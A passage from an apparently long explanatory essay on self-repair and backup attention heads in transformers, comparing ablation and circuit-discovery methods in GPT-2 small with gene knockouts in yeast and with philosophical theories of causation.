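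Most backups probably don't have an on switch either. Ahmad and colleagues reasoned that a component with such a switch would stay at its resting level until the signal had weakened enough, whereas one always coupled to the signal would change gradually. They tested ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. As the signal weakened, seven changed roughly linearly, all in the opposite direction to the signal. The other three did not fit this pattern, so the evidence does not rule out a switch in some heads.

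"Feedback" is still an imperfect name for what happens in a network. In a cell, a backup can restore a missing product, and the restored product can then reduce the backup's activity. A transformer's forward pass has no such loop, so a backup head cannot correct its output if it compensates too much or too little. This may be one reason repair sometimes overshoots.

### Why partial ablation does not avoid self-repair

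A geneticist who suspects transcriptional adaptation can try a morpholino, which avoids it because it does not set off RNA decay. This does not depend on the morpholino being partial, and a knockdown can still trigger feedback. Weakening a network component instead of removing it therefore may not help in the same way.

We should therefore expect a partial ablation to produce partial self-repair. In the Colosseum example with repair, removing a head that contributed 4 lowered the gap by only 1. If an experimenter removes half of the head's contribution and the later components respond in proportion, they make up 1.5 of the 2 removed, and the gap falls by 0.5. Doubling this to estimate the effect of a full removal gives 1 again, which still understates the head's contribution of 4.

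The assumption of a proportional response has some support. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each component's response at three signal strengths in the four larger models they studied. The lines predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. A partial ablation could still avoid triggering repair by a component that responds only to a large loss.

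### Training after a removal

Organisms can also adapt slowly, as when yeast without a gene acquires helpful mutations in other genes. Slow adaptation can also happen during development. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe how mouse cells that had stopped dividing became able to divide again when researchers removed the gene *Rb1*. Cells from mice that had lacked *Rb1* throughout development could not, at least partly because they had more of a related protein.

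The nearest counterpart in networks is further training after a removal, because it can change the weights of the remaining parts. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied this in three small language models, including DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They trained the models to label the names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

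DistilBERT recovered almost completely. Its F1 score, which combines how many names it found with how often its labels were right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning. It rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

After retraining, the neurons that responded most to place names were in different layers. The last layer had the largest share before pruning, 22%. After retraining it had 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. The neurons that took over had often already responded to related words. One had responded strongly to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is not clear enough for firm conclusions.

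These changes, unlike self-repair, are stored in the weights, so the retrained neurons would keep their new roles even if someone put the pruned neurons back.

The study is weaker evidence that removed concepts come back quickly. The models originally needed only three passes through the data to learn the task, so recovering in two is not remarkable. The retraining data also contained labelled place names, so it retaught the models exactly what they had lost.

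The comparison with random pruning is not convincing either. Lo and colleagues report that DistilGPT2, another of the models, recovered more slowly from losing random neurons than from losing the same number of place-name neurons. But random pruning had lowered its score by 0.22, and pruning the place-name neurons had lowered it by only 0.05. In the first two passes, the randomly pruned model regained more, 0.11 compared with 0.07. The model that lost its place-name neurons ended well above its original score, which suggests that it had not finished learning the task before the pruning.

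Further training does not necessarily restore what was removed. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the cancelling between neighbouring layers while continuing to train a model, the model did not develop another way to produce it. Training rewards better predictions, so we expect a lost function to return if it improves predictions on the training data, and a side effect to return only by chance.

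### Did robustness evolve for its own sake?

Biologists disagree about why organisms can tolerate the loss of so many genes. Libiseller-Egger, Coltman and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness*, divide the explanations into three groups, each of which has a counterpart in the debate about self-repair:

| Explanation | In organisms | In networks |
|---|---|---|
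| Adaptive | Selection favoured organisms that could withstand mutations | Training with dropout, or "natural dropout", favoured networks that could withstand damage |
| Congruent | Robustness to mutations is a by-product of coping with changing environments | Self-repair is a by-product of coping with varied text |
| Intrinsic | Complex networks of genes are robust anyway | Some repair follows from the design, as with normalization |

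The main problem for the adaptive explanation is that a spare copy of a gene is useful only if the other copy fails, and mutations are rare. *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells* notes that the advantage of a spare copy is too small to preserve duplicates unless the mutation rate is exceptionally high or the population exceptionally large.

Viruses may be an exception, since many mutate quickly and have huge populations. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on a virus that infects bacteria. When several virus particles infect the same cell, working proteins from one can make up for faulty proteins from another. Populations that evolved with many shared infections became less robust to mutations than populations that evolved with few, apparently because robustness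 benefits a virus more when other viruses rarely compensate for its mutations.

Training with dropout is similar to evolving with a very high mutation rate, because dropout switches off parts of the network at every step. It is therefore the most plausible case of training directly rewarding robustness. But models trained without dropout also show self-repair, so dropout cannot fully explain it.

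The congruent explanation has better support in some organisms. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* describes a study in which viruses selected for surviving heat also became better at withstanding mutations. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* used data on deletions of nearly all non-essential yeast genes. Deletions that made yeast more sensitive to its environment also tended to make it more sensitive to other mutations and to chance variation. The same mechanisms therefore seem to protect against all three, although this does not show which kind of protection selection favoured.

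Libiseller-Egger and colleagues found evidence against the congruent explanation. They used 489 computer models of the chemical reactions in bacteria and fungi to estimate how likely random losses of reactions were to stop each organism from growing. If coping with varied environments had made organisms robust to mutations, those able to live on more carbon sources should have been harder to disable, but they found no such correlation. However, their measure treats each reaction as either working or not, so it covers redundancy between chemical pathways but not feedback, which is more like self-repair.

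Natural selection can also make a population look more robust than it is. Tawfeeq and colleagues discuss the example of Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. Blocking Hsp90 in wild yeast exposes the effects of genetic variants that the protein had hidden. But in yeast that had accumulated mutations with little natural selection, one study found that blocking Hsp90 made the strains *less* varied. In the wild yeast, selection had probably removed many of the variants that Hsp90 could not hide and preserved those it could. Such selection cannot explain self-repair in networks, because experimenters ablate components whether or not the network can cope without them.

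The congruent explanation is most plausible for backup heads, which are also useful in ordinary text. It would be easier to test in networks than in most organisms. Researchers could train copies of one network on narrow or varied text, with or without dropout, and compare how much the same ablations reduce their performance.

### What experimenters on networks can do

*The Hydra Effect* points out that neural networks are almost the opposite of most systems in which people study causes. Experimenters know every parameter of a network, can read all its internal values at once, and can quickly run as many interventions as they like.

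Researchers can repeat a run on a network almost exactly, which geneticists cannot do with an animal. Tawfeeq and colleagues describe worms that all carried the same mutation in the gene *tbx-9*. Some developed abnormally and others did not, partly because they happened to make different amounts of Hsp90. If a network gives different results on the same input, the experimenter can usually trace the difference to the set-up, such as the replacement value.

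For studying compensation, the most useful advantage of networks over genomes is that an experimenter can remove one component and hold a suspected backup at its normal output. Holding a head at its normal output affects the rest of the network only through that head, so it is far more precise than disabling *upf3a* in zebrafish.

Geneticists have one advantage in that they can usually start from a known gene. *The Hydra Effect* notes that a network's parameters have no obvious meaning and that it is unclear whether to study neurons, groups of neurons or something else. An attention head that copies names may have other functions, and even an exact measurement of the damage from removing it would not separate these functions.

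## What it means to say a component matters when a backup exists

An attention head may matter to an answer even if the model gives the same answer without it. A component can matter in at least four ways:

- It is necessary, so the model would not give the answer without it.
- It is sufficient given the rest, so its output on this run would produce the answer even if no other component supplied the same information.
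- It did the work, meaning that the answer on this run came about through it.
- It would do the work if another component failed.

Two toy circuits show that one of these claims can be true when another is false. In both, the output Y is 1 if component A or component B supplies a signal, and 0 if neither does. In the first circuit, A and B are both active. In the second, A is active and B is a backup that supplies the signal only when A is absent.

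| | A and B, when both are active | A, when B is its backup | B, as the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | No | No | No |
| Sufficient given the rest | Yes | Yes | No, because it is silent on this run |
| Did the work | Yes, each with the other | Yes | No |
| Would do the work if the other failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing one component at a time tests only the top row, where the answer is always "no".

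Philosophers call the first case overdetermination and the second preemption. In their standard example, from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike together and either would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock gets there first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle on its own but played no part in breaking it.

### What theories of causation make of the two circuits

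Most causal methods in interpretability assume a counterfactual theory of causation, as Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. In the version David Lewis formalized in 1973, an event E depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Ablating a component and letting the rest of the model respond tests whether E would occur without C. In both toy circuits, Y depends on neither A nor B, so this simple test finds no cause of Y.

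Even if C failed this test, Lewis counted it as a cause of E when a chain of dependences led from C to E. Suppose that in the backup circuit, A's signal reaches Y through a relay, which acts after B has already stayed silent. Removing the relay makes Y fail, and the relay depends on A, so A is a cause. When A and B are both active, there is no such chain from A to Y, because B still supplies the signal whichever link on A's side we remove.

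Chains of dependence also count some things as causes that we would not accept. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Mueller expects that in most neural networks, dependence will carry through a chain reliably only where everything passes through a bottleneck, such as the whole residual stream.

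The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause lets us hold other parts of the system fixed. Roughly, C is an actual cause of E if changing C would change E with some set of other variables held at their actual values, and no smaller part of C would suffice. In the backup circuit, if we hold B at its actual output of 0 and remove A, Y falls to 0, so A is a cause and B is not. When both are active, holding B at its actual output of 1 keeps Y at 1 even if we remove A, so A alone is not a cause. But removing A and B together does change Y, so the pair is a cause and each is part of it. An earlier definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl counts each as a cause on its own.

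Halpern's test of A in the backup circuit essentially measures A's direct effect, the measurement Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers in GPT-2 small.

However, the test counts too many components as causes when one component erases another's output. Suppose P adds 1 to the answer's score, N responds to P by subtracting 1, and the rest of the model adds 0.5. The answer is correct whenever the total is above 0. The total is 0.5 with or without P. But if we hold N at −1 and remove P, the total falls to −0.5 and the answer is wrong. Halpern's definition therefore counts P as a cause of the correct answer, although P and N together contribute nothing.

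In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther argue that counterfactual theories have moved further from their core idea to cope with such counterexamples. Their preferred analysis (Andreas and Günther 2022) starts from a model with only partial information about which events occur. Roughly, c is a cause of e if adding c to such a model guarantees e, even though the model did not already settle whether e occurs. This is closer to sufficiency than to necessity, and it handles overdetermination. Mueller doubts that theories of this general type would help experimenters much, because it would be hard to distinguish causes from strong correlations. Interventions are easy to perform in networks, so Mueller recommends keeping the counterfactual theory and being more careful about what its tests can miss.

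### Redundant causes in networks

Mueller treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and argues that simple ablations would find the main component but miss its backup. But ablation finds the main component only if the backup is imperfect. In the toy circuit, the backup fully compensates, so removing A changes nothing, just as stopping Suzy does not save the bottle.

Overdetermination is harder to search for than preemption. In a case of preemption, an experimenter who already knows the main component can remove it and see what takes over, but in a case of overdetermination there may be no known component to start from. In Mueller's example, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. Either neuron alone brings the third close to its maximum, so removing one of them has very little effect.

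The two neurons could have different functions. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, while the third helps the model predict the names of countries. The first two could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but they would respond differently to more varied text.

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their effects usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. Mueller argues that missing a few redundant components could still matter, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then keep missing the same kinds.

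Effects in networks come in degrees, but circuit searches usually apply a threshold that turns them into a yes or no. These puzzles can therefore still apply, even though they concern causes that are either present or absent.

A component can also matter to another component while having little effect on the output. An earlier study of Pythia-70M had found a feature in an attention layer that helps continue sequences such as "1, 2, 3". A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that researchers extract with a separately trained network. The published circuit included no inputs to this feature, because the search had kept only features that affected the final answer. Mueller reran the search with the feature's own activation as the target and found a chain from features for particular numbers, to features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Including such local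 causes can quickly make the circuit too large to understand.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) relate the problem of redundant causes to which experiments can find which parts of a circuit. They sort edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another, by how the receiving component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

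They built each gate in a toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1, except that in the ADDER gate the second head outputs 1.5. If x is the sum of the heads' outputs and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the gates work as follows:

| Gate | Receiver's output | Both heads | One head removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
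| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 |

Their first corollary extends Heimersheim and Nanda's point about components that need both inputs (AND gates) or only one (OR gates). Noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. Both recover complete ADDER gates, because each input changes the output on its own.

The search method determines how much of an OR gate noising misses. A greedy search tests edges in turn and discards any that seem unimportant. Removing the first edge of an OR gate doesn't change the output, so the search discards it. Removing the second edge as well makes the output collapse, so the search keeps that one. It therefore finds only one of the two edges, and the search order determines which. Methods that estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact find neither edge.

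A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output while everything outside it is corrupted. Chen and colleagues call it complete if removing it from the model ruins the model's performance. Their second corollary describes the smallest circuit that does best on each measure. For faithfulness, that circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, because one is enough to keep the gate working. For completeness, it contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, because losing one is enough to break the gate. A search that rewards only faithfulness and small size therefore favors circuits without backups. The simple IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues tested fits this well, since it had no backup heads.

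Chen and colleagues propose running noising and denoising side by side and selecting edges by their combined effect. Comparing the circuits found by each method alone also shows which type of gate each edge belongs to. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

They tested the approach in GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, and making a pronoun agree with its noun. Removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged performance noticeably more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. Circuits from the combined method also varied less between repeated searches. With one of the search methods, 1,000-edge IOI circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by about 90 more edges, on average, than those found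 by the combined method.

When Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading into the same component, the results broadly matched the gates' definitions. For example, removing one edge of a supposed OR gate had little effect. In the IOI circuit, the edges of an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. This is an example of the overdetermination that Mueller could not yet cite, though it occurs in a small model and between edges instead of whole components.

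In practice, the sorting mislabels ordinary ADDER edges as AND if the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the two circuits should be the same size, which is convenient but which they cannot derive. They also concede that their circuits are generally no more faithful than existing ones, so the benefit is largely theoretical.

The combined method may also miss backups that are completely silent. In the toy backup circuit, B outputs 0 on the clean prompt because A is active, and 0 on a corrupted prompt that gives neither component anything to signal. Noising and denoising B both replace 0 with 0, so neither has any effect. Injecting a high activation into an inactive component, as Mueller recommends, would find B because it gives B an output that it didn't have on either prompt. A greedy search could also find B if it happened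 to discard A first.

### The interaction inside a noising score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how noising and denoising differ. Let Y(rest, component) be the model's score, where the first entry is the prompt that the rest of the model receives and the second is the prompt that supplies the component's output. Later components are free to respond. Then:

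noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE), though other researchers assign these names differently. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction (INT):

NIE = PIE + INT

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

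The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In the Colosseum example, noising and denoising both changed the gap by 8, so the interaction was zero. The toy circuits give these values, with each ADDER input contributing 1:

| Component | Noising (NIE) | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input to an ADDER gate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
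| Either input to an AND gate | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Either input to an OR gate | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A, when B is its backup | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B, as a silent backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative interaction therefore cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption, and an interaction of zero does not rule out a backup.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction's size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because the right answer is known. But in 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked, every interaction was practically zero, so a method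 could do well on these benchmarks and still fail on trained models.

In trained models, noising and denoising can rank the same heads very differently. The researchers compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The drop from 0.919 to 0.15 therefore reflects both a different corruption and a larger model.

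Rankings can agree and still be wrong. Swapping the names in a sentence preserves the repetition, so it barely disturbs the heads that detect repeated names. With this corruption, noising ranked none of the circuit's four induction heads in the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. When unrelated names were used instead, noising ranked one of those four heads second.

The table below gives some results for unrelated names, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with ranks out of 144 in brackets. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Duplicate-token heads detect that a name has appeared before, and S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

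| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.08 (12) | −0.10 | −0.02 (128) |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 (142) | 0.00 | −0.36 (141) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |
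| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 | 0.54 (5) |

The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Each can supply part of the answer, but on a clean prompt the rest of the model already supplies it, so losing one has little effect. The two methods also give conflicting results for the name movers themselves. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head by denoising but the third most harmful by noising.

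Ranking heads by denoising alone, which leaves out the interaction, would recover these heads but miss others that the circuit needs. Noising places all nine of the circuit's previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising places only 5.5 of them there. These nine heads signal that a name is repeated, which helps only if later heads can use the signal to choose between the names. On the corrupted prompt no name is repeated and neither candidate name appears, so restoring one such head achieves almost nothing, and its importance lies almost entirely in the interaction.

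Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic. It can show that a component's importance depends on the state of the rest of the model, but not which other components are responsible. Three of the four name-mover-like backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so their negative interactions did not come from standing in for the name movers. Head 11.2, by contrast, had an interaction of almost zero and appeared harmful on both measures, yet it began to help once the name movers were gone. It resembles the silent backup in the toy circuit, except that Head 11.2 did harm in the intact model, while the silent backup did nothing.

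Averages can also hide what a component does on a particular run. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the size of its average. A claim that one of these heads was responsible for the model's behavior may therefore be true for only some prompts.

### Do robust systems have separable causes?

Philosophers of biology have debated a more radical worry, that the parts of a robust system may not have separate causal roles. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* sets out the case Sandra Mitchell made for it in 2008 and 2009. She said that up to 30% of gene knockouts have little or no visible effect, though other estimates are 10 to 15%. If a duplicate gene has compensated for the missing one, researchers can remove the duplicate too. But the rest of the genetic network may instead have reorganized, so that other genes now affect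 one another differently. Mitchell argued that such a system violates modularity, a condition central to the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation.

Modularity means that we can override what normally sets one variable and leave every other causal relationship unchanged. Boone illustrates this with a mousetrap. Pulling the hammer back by hand breaks the connection between the catch and the hammer's position, but the spring still determines how hard the hammer strikes from there. If moving the hammer also changed how the spring worked, we could not tell the two influences apart. Mitchell concluded that biology needs new methods of causal inference and new concepts of causation.

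Boone replies first that an apparently harmless knockout may have an effect nobody has looked for. The German Mouse Clinic, which tests mutant mice systematically, examined more than 80 strains in its early years and found previously unknown traits in 95% of them. Mice without the gene for one hormone receptor seemed normal until researchers made them swim for an unrelated test. Their fur took unusually long to dry, which led to the discovery of a gland defect. Researchers who test a network on one narrow task may also miss effects, because a head with no effect on IOI may matter in other text.

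Boone's second reply is that robustness often comes from feedback, and that changes caused by feedback are effects of the intervention. The main example is Purkinje cells, neurons that rely on a flow of sodium to fire in bursts. When Swensen and Bean partly blocked this flow with a drug in 2005, the outward flow of potassium fell by about half, and the bursts continued. The potassium flow fell without any rewiring of the cell, because potassium channels respond to the electrical signal, whose shape the drug had changed. In mice that lacked a gene for one sodium channel, the cells compensated differently, mainly by letting in more calcium.

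This works better for the drug than for the knockout. In the knockout mice, calcium also had a weaker effect on potassium flow than usual, so one of the cell's causal relationships had changed, even if that change was "downstream" of the knockout. Boone accepts that modularity may hold only on certain timescales, which concedes part of Mitchell's point.

Mitchell's worry applies much less to a frozen network. An ablation overrides one component and leaves the weights of all the others unchanged, so modularity holds exactly throughout a run. Self-repair therefore shows that total effects are a poor guide to components' separate causal roles, not that components lack such roles.

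Boone describes a remaining difficulty for systems without feedback loops, which include a transformer computing its next token. Many methods for discovering causes assume that a cause will be statistically related to its effect. This assumption fails if two pathways between them cancel. Eating fish might lower the risk of dementia through omega-3 fats and raise it by exactly as much through mercury, so that fish consumption and dementia would appear unrelated. Boone suggests that exact cancellation, which researchers usually dismiss as vanishingly unlikely, may be quite likely in robust systems. Self-repair is a reason to take this possibility seriously in neural networks too.

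Another response is to keep ordinary causal claims but choose more carefully what they are about or what background they assume. *Functional Stability and Systems Level Causation* (Strand and Oftedal, 2009) argues from knockout experiments that counterfactual dependence can support causation at a higher level than the single gene. In the toy circuits, Y depends on whether at least one of A and B can act, though not on either one individually. *A call for a better understanding of causation in cell biology* (Bizzarri, Brash and colleagues, 2019) similarly urges biologists to move beyond asking whether something is "necessary and sufficient".

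We can also keep the claim about a single component and state when it holds. In the backup circuit, A is necessary only while B is inactive. The two measurements of the name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation* support such conditional claims. The damage with the backups free to respond is the better guide to what the ablated model will do, while the larger damage with the backups held still is closer to what the name movers contributed before ablation.

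## Double knockouts: removing components together

If a backup component keeps a model's answer correct after another component is removed, removing both should reveal the damage. Geneticists use double knockouts for the same purpose. They first have to decide how much damage to expect from two unrelated losses, since those also do more harm than one.

### Interactions between genes

Yeast geneticists usually measure a mutant's fitness, meaning how well its colonies grow compared with those of normal yeast. Suppose that a mutant without gene A has a fitness of 0.9, and so does a mutant without gene B. If the two losses have nothing to do with each other, each should cost the yeast a tenth of its growth whether or not the other gene is present. The expected fitness of the double mutant is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The interaction is the difference between the fitness f that researchers observe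 and this expectation:

interaction = f(without A and B) − f(without A) × f(without B)

If the double mutant's actual fitness is 0.3, the interaction is 0.3 − 0.81 = −0.51. We would expect a negative interaction like this if each gene could compensate for the loss of the other.

In the extreme case, which geneticists call synthetic lethality, an organism survives the loss of either gene but dies without both. This is often true of related gene pairs in the cancer cells mentioned earlier. Synthetic lethality is useful in the search for cancer drugs because a drug that blocks one gene's product could kill a tumour that has already lost the other gene, while sparing healthy cells that still have it.

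Two losses can also do less harm than expected. If A and B make parts of the same protein complex, and the complex fails if either part is missing, then losing the second part has no further effect. The double mutant's fitness stays at 0.9, and the interaction is +0.09.

### Mapping interactions in yeast

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues constructed more than 23 million double mutants to test most of the possible pairs among yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. On average, each gene interacted negatively with about 2% of the genes they tested it against.

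A healthy double mutant does not rule out a backup, because a third gene may be able to do the same work. Costanzo and colleagues found relatively few interactions for one group of transporters, proteins that move substances across membranes. These transporters belong to large families whose members can substitute for one another, so deleting two may still leave enough.

Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, therefore went on to triple mutants. To find a true three-way interaction, they had to subtract the interactions within each pair. If ε(AB) is the interaction between A and B, and f(A) is now short for the fitness of a mutant without A, the formula is

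three-way interaction = f(ABC) − f(A)f(B)f(C) − ε(AB)f(C) − ε(AC)f(B) − ε(BC)f(A)

Suppose that all three single mutants have a fitness of 0.9 and that only A and B interact, with the −0.51 from the earlier example. The expected fitness of the triple mutant is 0.729 − 0.51 × 0.9 = 0.27. A triple mutant with a fitness of 0.27 is very sick, but the single mutants and the interaction between A and B already predict this. If its fitness is only 0.05, there is a three-way interaction of −0.22.

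Kuzmin and colleagues tested 195,666 triple mutants and found 3,196 negative three-way interactions. In about two thirds of these, the third loss worsened an interaction that already existed between two of the genes. The rest linked genes that had shown no interaction in pairs. The researchers estimated from a more detailed check of one gene pair that the screen missed about 40% of real interactions and had a false positive rate of about 20%. They also mostly avoided genes with duplicates, so their results provide little evidence about how often a third copy compensates for the loss of two others.

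Three-way interactions were about a quarter weaker than two-way ones and occurred in a smaller share of combinations. But yeast has about 36 billion possible gene triples, compared with 18 million pairs, so Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that it has about 100 times as many three-way interactions as two-way ones.

Single knockouts therefore greatly understate how many genes yeast needs. Only about a fifth of its genes are essential when removed one at a time, but Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that a minimal genome would need more than 70% of them once we count two-way interactions. If we also count three-way interactions, a minimal genome that still allowed normal growth might need nearly all of them.

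### Interactions depend on the scale

Whether the effects of two removals interact can depend on how an experimenter measures the damage. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the correct one leads by 3 logits. Removing component A or component B alone lowers the lead by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. The table also gives the probability of the correct answer and the loss, a common measure of error equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

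| | Lead in logits | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Without A, or without B | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Without both | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Without both, if the separate effects simply added | 1 | 0.809 | 0.205 |

A and B do not interact when the damage is measured in logits. In probability, removing both does about one and a half times as much damage as the two separate removals added together, and the loss also rises by more than the sum of the two separate increases. Both excesses arise because the curve that turns logits into probabilities is steeper at a lead of 1 than at a lead of 3, so neither shows that A and B cover for each other.

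Accuracy can be even more misleading. If removing each component lowered the lead by 2, the model would still answer correctly with either A or B removed, but not with both removed. This would look like synthetic lethality, although the two effects add exactly.

Logits are usually the best scale for this question in a language model, because components' outputs add there, apart from the effect of normalization. Any departure from addition is then evidence of how the components affect one another or a shared later component. The multiplication rule in yeast is also an addition rule on a log scale, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

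The choice of what to measure matters in genetics too. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes a study that measured gene activity across the genome, rather than growth, in yeast lacking various enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. The most common kind of genetic interaction, or epistasis, was one the researchers called mixed epistasis, in which different groups of genes responded differently to the same combined deletion. A single number such as growth would not have shown these differences.

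### Removing the name movers and their backups

In the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups interact strongly even in logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports how far the score, the correct name's lead over the wrong one, fell from its normal value of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss from joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
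| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group seems to matter much while the other is present, but removing both lowers the score by about half. Random sets of the same size showed almost no interaction.

Even the joint removal underestimates what these heads contributed, because a double knockout can trigger repair just as a single one can. The name movers alone had a direct effect of 2.52, nearly twice the damage from removing all eleven heads. Much of the remaining repair probably comes from elsewhere in the model. When the researchers removed only the name movers, the combined direct effect of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. This increase is only slightly larger than the increase in the eight backups, and it includes any change in the suppressing heads.

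### Searching for backups after the main component is gone

Researchers already knew which heads were the backups in the IOI circuit. They could find unknown backups by removing the main components and then looking for anything that has become more important. Geneticists have done this with triple mutants. *Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* describes yeast without *ASF1* and *CAC1*, two partly redundant genes for proteins that help package DNA. When both were missing, a third protein, Rdh54, compensated and attached more strongly to the chromosomes.

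*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this idea into a score for attention heads. The experimenter supplies a set S of main components, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of removing u twice, once with S in place and once after removing S. The score is the difference:

score(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, so the experimenter does not have to specify the correct answer. The subtraction matters because some heads are important with or without S, while a backup should become *more* important when S is removed.

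The need for two measurements follows from the proof mentioned earlier, that a silent backup and a useless component can look identical in the intact model. The proof uses a very simple model. Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is not. Let b be the activation of a backup and n the activation of a useless component, both normally 1. Leaving out a constant, the answer's logit is

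q + (1 − q) × b

While q is 1, the logit is 1 whatever b is. Ablating b or n, or changing either slightly, has no effect. Once q is 0, the logit equals b, so ablating b, the backup, lowers the logit from 1 to 0. Ablating n still has no effect, because n is not in the formula.

The method can also find backups that a search through pairs would miss. Suppose that S contains two heads, s₁ and s₂. The change in u's effect after removing both is

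I(u, s₁) + I(u, s₂) + I(u, s₁, s₂)

Each of the first two terms is the damage from removing that pair together, minus the damage from removing each head alone. The last term is the damage from removing all three heads that the single effects and pairwise interactions don't explain. If any one of the three heads is enough to produce the answer, removing one or two of them does nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers the logit by 1, so the three-way interaction is 1. We can detect this interaction with a single comparison, with and without S.

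When S contains more heads, the sum includes interactions of every higher order, however nonlinear the model is. The sum does not show which interactions were responsible, and positive and negative ones can cancel. The higher orders did not matter much in the IOI circuit, since the ranking was almost as good when the researchers used only pairwise interactions.

### How well the search works

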